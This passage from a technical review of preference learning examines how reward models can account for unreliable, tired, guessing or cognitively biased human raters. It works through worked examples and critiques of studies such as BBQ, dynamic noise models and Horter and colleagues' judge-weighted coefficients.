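The simulations on artificial items are harder to interpret. Coefficients were spread evenly from −1 to 1, so half the workers tended to report the wrong answer. Their answers roughly cancelled those of the other half, so a model with one coefficient for everyone could learn almost nothing. When coefficients ranged from 0 to 1 and data were scarce, this simpler model did better than one with separate coefficients. In the smallest dataset, 500 workers made 2,000 comparisons, an average of four each, which is too few to judge a worker's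 reliability. Dividing each worker's answers between conditions would leave even fewer for each estimate.

### What a negative coefficient means

A rater with a negative coefficient tends to choose the lower-reward option, and does so more consistently as the difference in reward grows. If Ben had picked A in only 2 of 10 comparisons, his coefficient would have been −0.69, and his answers would have been as informative as Ana's.

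In the face task, a worker with a negative coefficient might be malicious, or might have misread the question and picked the younger face. On a question of taste, a worker with the same coefficient could be sincere and have the opposite preferences. Reversing that person's answers would count a vote for B as a vote for A. Discarding the answers is less drastic but still loses that person's preferences. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested several rules for filtering annotators on subjective tasks and found that the rules often remove people who merely disagree.

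Changing the sign of every reward and every coefficient leaves the choice probabilities the same, so the learner must also determine which raters are honest. Starting every rater's coefficient at 0.8 in effect trusts the majority of answers, which can fail even when most raters are honest. Suppose 60% of raters have β = 0.5 and 40% have β = −2. On a pair with a reward gap of 1, only 42% of answers favour the better option, so the algorithm starts with the ranking reversed, and nothing in the choices would correct it. A few gold questions, whose answers are already known, would settle the direction.

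Shejole and colleagues report that starting every worker at a negative value works as well as starting at the corresponding positive one. The symmetry explains why both starts fit the choices equally well, but the negative start should produce a reversed ranking. Their code may correct the sign in a step the paper does not describe.

Tiredness alone should not produce a negative coefficient, because noise moves choice probabilities toward 50–50 but not past it. If the fitted coefficient for someone's evening answers is negative, a preference shift, a misunderstanding or chance is a better explanation. By chance, a rater with β = 0.5 who judges ten pairs with a reward gap of 1 will get more wrong than right about 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues restrict coefficients to positive values because language models seldom act as adversaries, and the same restriction seems reasonable for a trusted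 rater's coefficient in each condition.

### Low sensitivity or occasional guessing?

Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, describe unreliability differently. In their method, called BBQ, a rater makes an informed judgement with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(A over B) = q × σ(Δ) + (1 − q) × ½

Here q lies between 0 and 1, so BBQ can ignore a rater who reverses every answer but can't learn from the reversal.

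The two models can predict the same accuracy on one pair and different accuracies on another. With a gap of 2, a rater with q = 0.5 and a rater with β = 0.4 both pick the better option 69% of the time. With a gap of 5, the first rater picks it 75% of the time and the second 88%. A rater who guesses half the time still makes many mistakes on easy pairs, while a less sensitive rater makes few. Accuracy on easy pairs could therefore show whether tired raters guess on some comparisons without reading them or read all of them less well.

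BBQ also uses an EM algorithm whose likelihood never falls between iterations. Its expectation step calculates the chance that each answer was informed. Suppose an informed rater would pick A 90% of the time, and this rater has q = 0.8. If she picks A, the chance that her answer was informed is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.10) = 88%. If she picks B, it is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.10) = 44%. The algorithm weights each answer by this chance when it updates the rewards. It then averages the chances over all her answers, with an adjustment for a prior, to get her new q. BBQ can therefore discount individual answers, even from a rater who is usually reliable.

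Unlike the face and passage data, most of the datasets in this study record preferences, including comparisons of chatbot answers and of compressed images. In one set from unscreened raters, BBQ correctly ranked the reference image first, while Crowd-BT and a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry did not. On all the other datasets, all three methods ranked the same item first. When Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the data, BBQ most often ranked the same item first as it had on the full dataset. This shows its rankings are stable, but a method with a constant bias could be stable too.

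### One coefficient per rater and condition

Yamagata, Shejole, Xu, Aczel and their colleagues all give each rater or judge a single measure of reliability. None of them tests the natural extension of letting that measure change with the rater's condition.

The analyst can use the algorithm unchanged by treating Ana in her first hour and Ana in her sixth as two workers whose comparisons overlap. If time of day also matters, the analyst can group her answers by both hours worked and time of day. But if every shift starts at nine, the sixth hour is always mid-afternoon, and the analyst can't separate the effect of long work from the effect of time of day. Staggered start times would solve this.

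Dividing the data leaves few answers in each cell, so shrinkage is necessary, which means pulling poorly measured coefficients toward a default value. Shejole and colleagues pull them toward zero, a sensible precaution against unknown workers who may be spammers. But using the same shrinkage for each condition could create a false effect of tiredness. Suppose Ana picks the better of two options with a gap of 1 exactly 80% of the time, whether fresh or tired. Without shrinkage, the estimate of β is 1.39 in both conditions. With the researchers' default setting, it is 1.31 if she made 100 comparisons while fresh and 0.90 if she made ten while tired, so her rationality coefficient appears to fall by about 31% when nothing has changed.

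It would be better to pull each cell toward what the other data predict for it:

log β(s, z) = a_s + w·z + u(s, z)

The term a_s is the rater's usual reliability, w·z is the typical effect of the condition, and u(s, z) is the rater's departure from that effect. A prior keeps u close to zero unless the data clearly show otherwise. Including a_s also helps if careless raters tend to stop early, because late answers would then come mostly from careful raters, and a model without a_s would underestimate the effect of tiredness.

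Suppose Ana has β = 2 when fresh, and six hours of work halves β for a typical rater, so her predicted β after six hours is 1. Her late answers alone give an estimate of 0.5. If the effect of tiredness on log β varies between raters with a standard deviation of 0.3, combining the prediction with her answers gives an estimate of about 0.90 after 35 late comparisons and 0.62 after 425. These figures assume that the rewards are known and that the two options in each comparison differ in reward by 1. Most annotation projects could therefore estimate the average effect of tiredness much more easily than its effect on a particular person.

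The exponential form has no closed formula for updating w, even with Pólya–Gamma variables, but standard numerical methods can estimate w. Xu and colleagues already fit the logarithm of each judge's coefficient by gradient descent, and replacing that logarithm with a_s + w·z would be a small change. If β were instead a weighted sum of the entries of z, the update would be a weighted regression with an exact solution, but β could become negative.

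### Conditions that nobody recorded

Sometimes the analyst knows the order of a rater's answers but not when she was tired or distracted. The analyst can then use a hidden Markov model to infer the rater's condition from the answers. The model assumes that the rater is in one of a few states, each with its own β, and has a fixed chance of switching states before each comparison.

Suppose Ana is either alert, with β = 2, or choosing at random, with β = 0, and has a 5% chance of switching before each choice. The learner assigns a 90% probability to her being alert. Allowing for a switch lowers this to 86%. She then picks the worse option from a pair whose rewards differ by 2, an error she would make 1.8% of the time when alert and 50% of the time when choosing at random. Bayes' rule lowers the probability that she is alert to 18%. Three correct answers on equally easy pairs raise it to 68%.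 The drone that discounted old observations of a walking person used the same calculation, because moving two probabilities a tenth of the way toward equal is equivalent to a 5% chance of switching.

After the session, the learner can use later answers to help estimate the person's state at earlier ones. It then weights each answer by the probability of each state, refits the rewards, the coefficients and the chance of switching, and repeats. If the chance of guessing did not depend on the previous state, the two-state version would be the same as BBQ's mixture. In the hidden Markov model it does depend on the previous state, so a mistake raises the estimated probability that the neighbouring answers were also guesses.

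Li, Shi, Li and Collins propose a model of this kind in *Dynamic noise estimation* (2024). They assume that a person switches between an engaged state and a random one, and they estimate the probability of each state trial by trial from the choices. In simulations, this model fit better and gave better parameter estimates than one with constant noise, especially when lapses of attention were long. They also tested it on four published datasets from learning and choice experiments, so the evidence does not cover comparisons of texts with unknown rewards.

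Unknown rewards make the problem harder because the learner has to infer which answers were mistakes. If a batch of prompts involves something the reward model leaves out, a run of attentive answers can look like a lapse in attention. Showing the prompts in a different random order to each rater would help, since those prompts would then not affect everyone at the same point.

The method also detects sudden lapses better than mild tiredness. If Ana has stopped paying attention altogether, ten answers on pairs with a gap of 1 typically multiply the odds of a lapse by about 77. If her β has fallen from 2 to 0.5, they multiply the odds of the tired state by about 9, and if it has fallen only to 1, by about 2. For gradual fatigue, recording the hours worked is easier and more reliable than inferring a worker's state from the answers.

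### Choosing whom to ask

A learner with several raters can also use their coefficients to decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) assumes that each person's β is known in advance. Before each question, the algorithm calculates how accurate its reward estimate would be, on average, after each person's answer, and selects the person whose answer would help most. The paper found that this person is often not the most rational one, because mistakes reveal how much two options differ in reward.

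For example, the learner may know that A is better than B but not whether the gap is 1 or 5. An answer from someone with β = 0.5 then gives 0.10 bits of information, compared with 0.06 bits from someone with β = 2. If the learner instead knows that the gap is 1 but not which option is better, an answer gives 0.04 bits at β = 0.5 and 0.47 bits at β = 2.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, found a clear benefit from asking the most reliable person. They simulated four teachers, each with a high β on a different kind of comparison, and trained agents on two control tasks. When the learner always asked the teacher with the highest β for each pair, the average final reward rose from 259 to 890 on a walking task. It rose from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task, although results there varied widely over the five runs. This result probably differs from Barnett and colleagues'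 because their learner takes each teacher's β into account when interpreting answers, so it can learn from the pattern of mistakes. Daniels-Koch and Freedman's learner does not adjust for reliability when it learns from the answers, so mistakes can only mislead it. They acknowledge that their selection rule is not feasible with real people, whose β the learner can't observe directly.

Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, ranks annotators with a recommender system that uses their past accuracy, mood and fatigue, as well as information about the item to be labelled. In simulations on five datasets, including clothing photographs and breast cancer patient records, this led to fewer annotation errors than a version without mood and fatigue. The accuracy of the trained models improved less. By design, mood and fatigue affected the simulated annotators' performance,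 so the results show the value of this information only if real people behave the same way. The annotators also assigned labels rather than comparing options.

This kind of scheduling can also stop the comparisons from overlapping, for example if alert raters get all the difficult pairs. Assigning a small share of the pairs at random would help.

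## Language-model training with a separate coefficient for each comparison

The methods for crowdworkers estimate a person's reliability from all their answers. But a reliable person can still fall for a trick question, and a language model trained on that person's choices may learn the same mistake. Horter and colleagues therefore set β separately for each recorded choice, or label, using a second language model to judge likely bias.

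The first example is the Linda problem. People read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and then decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second option, although it can't be more likely than the first, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

### From a bias score to a coefficient

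For each label, the judge estimates D, the probability that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The coefficient is then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

At D = θ the coefficient is 0.5, and k determines how steeply it falls as D rises. With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, a score of 0.3 gives β = 0.95 and a score of 0.5 gives β = 0.05. The reward model learns by minimising the sum, over all labels, of

−log σ(β × (r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

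D is a score for the chosen answer rather than for the question as a whole. A statistician who answers the Linda problem correctly gets a high β, even though the question is easy to get wrong. A doctor who diagnoses asthma only because the word appears on the patient's chart gets a low β.

Horter and colleagues used two language models as judges. For a small dataset, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking gave the biased answer the higher score in 98% of pairs. For a larger dataset, Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, compared the two answers in both orders and gave a probability that each was the more biased. It was systematically wrong about some types of bias, so they checked it on 20 annotated examples of each type and inverted its scores where necessary. After this calibration, it was right on 82.2% of pairs.

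Twenty examples are few for deciding whether to invert a judge's scores. If the scores are inverted whenever the judge gets more than half of the examples wrong, a judge that is right 60% of the time will have its scores inverted by mistake about 13% of the time.

Horter and colleagues chose k and θ by searching for values that best separated correct answers from biased ones on validation data. On the larger dataset, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. On the smaller one, k was 100 and θ was the median score, which makes β close to 0 or 1 for most labels.

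These settings suit data in which every pair contains one biased answer, unlike ordinary annotation data. If neither answer is biased and the judge gives each a score of 0.5, both labels get β = 0.05 under the larger dataset's settings, so a good comparison has almost no effect on training. Someone applying the method to ordinary data would have to choose θ again.

### Data and results

The smaller dataset, BRU, has 205 multiple-choice questions about eight biases, such as the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The larger one, CogBias, has about 29,000 questions about 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one. In CogBias, "correct" means the least biased option according to the dataset's own metric.

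Horter and colleagues simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people, so the experiments had no raters whose condition could be measured. By default, three labels favoured the biased answer for every one that favoured the correct answer. The researchers mention that time pressure makes biases more likely, but their judge has no information about how rushed or tired a rater was.

They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train the language model Mistral-7B-v0.1. For each question, the model generated several answers, and training made those with above-average reward more likely. On the 2,900 CogBias test questions, the trained model was correct 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. With β fixed at 1, the trained model was correct only 1.8% of the time. Fixed values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and a random β for each question did about as badly.

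They also varied the number of biased labels.

| Biased labels for each correct one | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, β from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Some of the gain over the untrained model may come only from the format of the answers, because training also rewarded answers that software could read as A or B. With equal numbers of biased and correct labels, the labels contain no information about which answer is right, yet the model trained with a fixed β still scored 5.5 points above the untrained one.

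On BRU, the method scored 49.2%, compared with 9–10% for a fixed β. The untrained model scored 8.3 points lower than the method, a difference of less than two of the test's 21 questions and not statistically significant. The BRU-trained model also scored higher than the untrained one on 100 CogBias questions about anchoring (44.3% against 37.7%), which suggests that it learned something more general than the answers to particular questions.

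Training a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with CogBias raised its score from 45.8% to 60.0%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the Mistral model trained with CogBias scored 0.5 points lower than the untrained one, not a significant change.

### A weighted loss, not a choice model

Suppose a question has one correct label with β = 1 and three biased labels with β = 0.05. Let g be the reward of the correct answer minus that of the biased one. The loss is

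−log σ(g) − 3 log σ(−0.05g)

The loss is lowest at g ≈ 2.45, so the reward model scores the correct answer higher even though three of the four labels are for the biased one. With β = 1 for every comparison, the loss is lowest at g = log(1/3) ≈ −1.10, and the reward model scores the biased answer higher.

The formula resembles the Boltzmann model, but it does not give choice probabilities because its coefficient depends on which answer the rater chose. In a choice model, the coefficient is set before the choice and applies to both options. At g = 2.45, the formula assigns 92% to choosing the correct answer (β = 1) and 47% to choosing the biased one (β = 0.05), which add up to 139%. It is better understood as a loss that gives some labels more influence than others.

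Dividing the two numbers by their sum would give proper probabilities, but the best fit to the four labels would then be g ≈ −1.56, and the biased answer would again have the higher reward. The normalised model gives the higher-reward answer a probability above one half, so it can fit a 75% majority for the biased answer only by giving that answer the higher reward.

A choice model can correct for the bias if it includes a term with a direction, like the η in Xing's log-odds formula. The observed log-odds of the correct answer are −1.10, so if the judge estimated that the bias adds 2.5 to the log-odds of the biased answer, the true gap would be 2.5 − 1.10 = 1.40. The probabilities add up to one, and each correct label still counts in favour of the correct answer. But the judge would have to estimate how strong the bias is, which is probably harder than estimating whether it is present.

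A proper choice model can also produce a weight that depends on the chosen answer. In the guessing model of Aczel and colleagues, the chance of a guess is the same whichever answer the rater picks, so the probabilities add up to one, and Bayes' rule then gives the weights.

### Lowering β and lowering a label's weight

Horter and colleagues describe a low β as giving a label less weight, but the two operations differ. Lowering β multiplies the reward gap inside the logistic function, while lowering a weight multiplies the label's whole contribution to the loss. For the same question with one correct label and three biased ones, the results are:

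| Treatment of the four labels | Fitted gap, correct minus biased |
|---|---|
| Full strength | −1.10 |
| Biased labels have β = 0.05 | +2.45 |
| Biased labels have weight 0.05 | +1.90 |
| All labels have β = 0.05 | −22 |
| All labels have weight 0.05 | −1.10 |

Giving only the biased labels either a low weight or a low β reverses the majority preference. The reward gap is wider with a low β because the gradient from a low-weight label grows as the reward model moves against that label, whereas the gradient from a label with β = 0.05 stays nearly constant until the gap is very large.

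Giving all the labels on a pair the same low weight leaves the best-fitting reward gap between the two answers unchanged, but giving them the same low β widens it. If a rater picks one answer 75% of the time, lowering β from 1 to 0.05 makes the gap 20 times as wide, from about 1.1 to 22, because the Boltzmann model implies that an answer must be far better for such a noisy rater to pick it that often. That inference is right if the rater is noisy but unbiased, and badly wrong if the rater is biased towards that answer. In practice, training may stop long before the gap reaches 22, because a low β also makes each training step smaller.

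The fitted gap favors the correct answer if the coefficients on the correct labels add up to more than those on the biased labels. In the example, the totals are 1 and 0.15. With a fixed β, the biased total is always three times the correct one (1 and 3, or 0.1 and 0.3), so no fixed value could have worked. A random β also fails, because on average it gives correct and biased labels the same weight.

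With k = 30 and θ = 0.40, a small difference in the judge's scores can reverse a three-to-one majority. If the biased answer scores 0.52 and the correct one 0.48, their coefficients are 0.027 and 0.083, so the single correct label just outweighs the other three.

### The judge supplies the correction

With equal numbers of correct and biased labels, the simulated choices favoured neither answer. A reward model trained with the judge's coefficients still led to 82.7% correct answers, close to the judge's own accuracy of 82.2%, so the information about which answers were correct must have come from the judge and its calibration. With three or five biased labels for each correct one, the choices favoured the wrong answer, and accuracy fell.

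The results for each type of bias fit this explanation. On CogBias, results improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β for all 21 types on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time. They improved by at most one point for the four types on which it was right less than 55% of the time.

The rule about adding coefficients suggests a threshold between the two groups. Suppose β is always 0 or 1 and the reward model learns one general tendency for each type of bias. If the judge is right about a share p of the questions, the coefficients on correct labels add up to p per question, and those on biased labels add up to 3(1 − p). The correct answer then gets the higher reward if p is above 75%. In the data, every type with almost no improvement had a judge accuracy below 80%. With five biased labels for each correct one, the threshold rises to 83%, which may be why the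 same judge was less useful there.

Horter and colleagues consider the method fairly insensitive to the judge's errors. They added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%, then recalculated the coefficients. They divided the average advantage in β that correct labels had when the judge was right by the average advantage that biased labels had when it was wrong. This ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.12, still above 1, the value they treat as the point of failure. However, they did not retrain the model with the noisy scores, and a ratio just above 1 isn't enough when biased labels outnumber correct ones by three to one. By the calculation above, a judge that is right 57% of the time would probably leave the biased answers ahead.

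They also point out that performance with a poor judge was no worse than with a fixed β. But it could hardly have been worse, since the average with a fixed β was only 1.8%. For the types of bias that the judge couldn't recognise, the trained model probably did much worse than the untrained one.

The experiments don't test the obvious alternative of discarding the human labels and training on the judge's verdicts alone. This alternative might have done better here, where most labels were wrong, but real raters are often right about things a judge can't assess. The case for combining labels and verdicts would be stronger if the method beat both the judge alone and the labels alone on real annotations.

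### Adjusting for how reliable feedback is expected to be

In a 2024 workshop paper, *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan also adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well a rater's feedback is expected to match the rater's true preferences, given the rater's knowledge and judgement. They are concerned that reward models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user and too little to whether it is true. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, models trained with their adjustment gave more weight to factual accuracy than models trained with existing methods.

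According to Horter and colleagues, this approach bases β on the question's difficulty, estimated either from signals such as clicks and time spent or by a model. This β doesn't depend on which answer the rater picks, so the probabilities of the possible answers add up to one. Time spent might also reflect the rater's condition.

Using a separate coefficient for each comparison can correct how a learner weighs truth against length. Suppose truth is worth 1 to raters and extra length is worth 0.5. Raters find truth hard to check, so β = 0.5 on pairs that differ only in truth, but β = 2 on pairs that differ only in length. They pick the true answer 62% of the time and the longer one 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 for every pair infers that truth is worth 0.5 and length 1, so it prefers a long false answer to a short true one. With the right coefficients, it recovers the correct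 values of 1 and 0.5. Giving the truth comparisons less weight in the fit would not help, because the best estimate for the value of truth would still be 0.5.

This works only if most raters pick the true answer. If they can't check the facts and 60% of them pick a false answer because it sounds confident, the log-odds of the true answer are −0.41. Dividing by a β of 0.5 makes the mistake worse, giving a reward gap of −0.81.

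Horter and colleagues used BRU to test a coefficient that depended only on the question. It produced 9.4% correct answers, about the same as the 9.9% with a fixed β. With a single β for each question and three biased labels for every correct one, the biased answer always has the larger total weight, so the test shows that this type of coefficient can't overcome a biased majority. The researchers take the result as a sign that such coefficients may be weak, but it is not evidence about cases where raters are noisy but right more often than not, which the Boltzmann model can handle.

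In the same test, a coefficient based only on the chosen answer led to 54.6% correct answers, and one that also used the question led to 50.2%. Horter and colleagues conclude that adding the question made the method worse. However, the first version scored 49.2% in the main BRU experiment, which used the same formula, so a difference of four or five points may be due to chance.

### Methods without an outside judge

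Other researchers estimate the reliability of labels from the labels themselves. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2025) infers the probability that each label is correct and uses it as a weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* estimates how reliable annotators are and gives more influence to labels they agree on.

Such methods can reduce the effect of scattered errors, but a bias that most raters share looks like agreement. Suppose a learner is built on the assumption that 20% of labels are accidental reversals, and its current rewards give the biased answer a 75% chance of winning. By Bayes' rule, it assigns a 92% probability to a biased label being genuine and a 57% probability to a correct label being genuine. It would therefore give more weight to the wrong labels. An outside judge can avoid this problem, but then the judge's own errors matter.

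The coefficient in Horter and colleagues' method also can't go below zero, so the method can't train a model to prefer the right answer when every label on a question favours the biased answer. A negative coefficient, as in the models in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, could make this possible, but only by counting each label as a vote for the answer the person rejected.

A designer could also distrust all labels equally. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, this can be done by strengthening the penalty for moving far from the model's starting point. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025), found that a weaker penalty worked better when the comparisons were perfectly reliable. When they were unreliable, only a strong penalty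 led to any improvement, but it also prevented the large changes that the model needed. A separate coefficient for each label could in principle avoid this trade-off by letting the model learn much more from good labels than from bad ones.

### The charge of paternalism

Lowering β because a rater chose the "wrong" answer overrides what the person said. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide what is true despite explicit feedback risks being paternalistic. They respond that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. They add that mental shortcuts may save people effort, but an assistant does not face the same limits and should not pass the resulting errors on to users who may accept its answers without much questioning.

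This is persuasive for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine which option is more likely. Other biases are harder to separate from preferences. Someone who finishes a failing project may be committing the sunk cost fallacy, or may care about keeping a promise, and the judge could give the same score in both cases. As with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, behaviour alone does not determine which explanation is right, so the score depends on the judge's assumptions.

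The judge may also share the biases it is supposed to detect. Horter and colleagues cite research showing that language models pick up cognitive biases from their training. They expect recognising a bias to be easier for a model than avoiding it, since its training data probably includes discussions of biases. The 98% accuracy on BRU supports this for well-known biases in textbook-style questions, but Mistral's failures on several CogBias types show that it is not always true.

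Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences that a bias hides. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first check whether annotations measure a genuine preference. If a rater had no prior preference, lowering β cannot recover one. The designer is then choosing what the assistant should value, and would need to defend that choice on other grounds.

A less intrusive approach would correct the rater's beliefs and leave their values alone. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* proposes interpreting feedback in light of what the evaluator believes, and analyses when this still leaves their values ambiguous. Designers could also explain the suspected bias and repeat the comparison, as in the drug-dosage example. If people still choose to finish the failing project after hearing the explanation, the low coefficient was probably a mistake.
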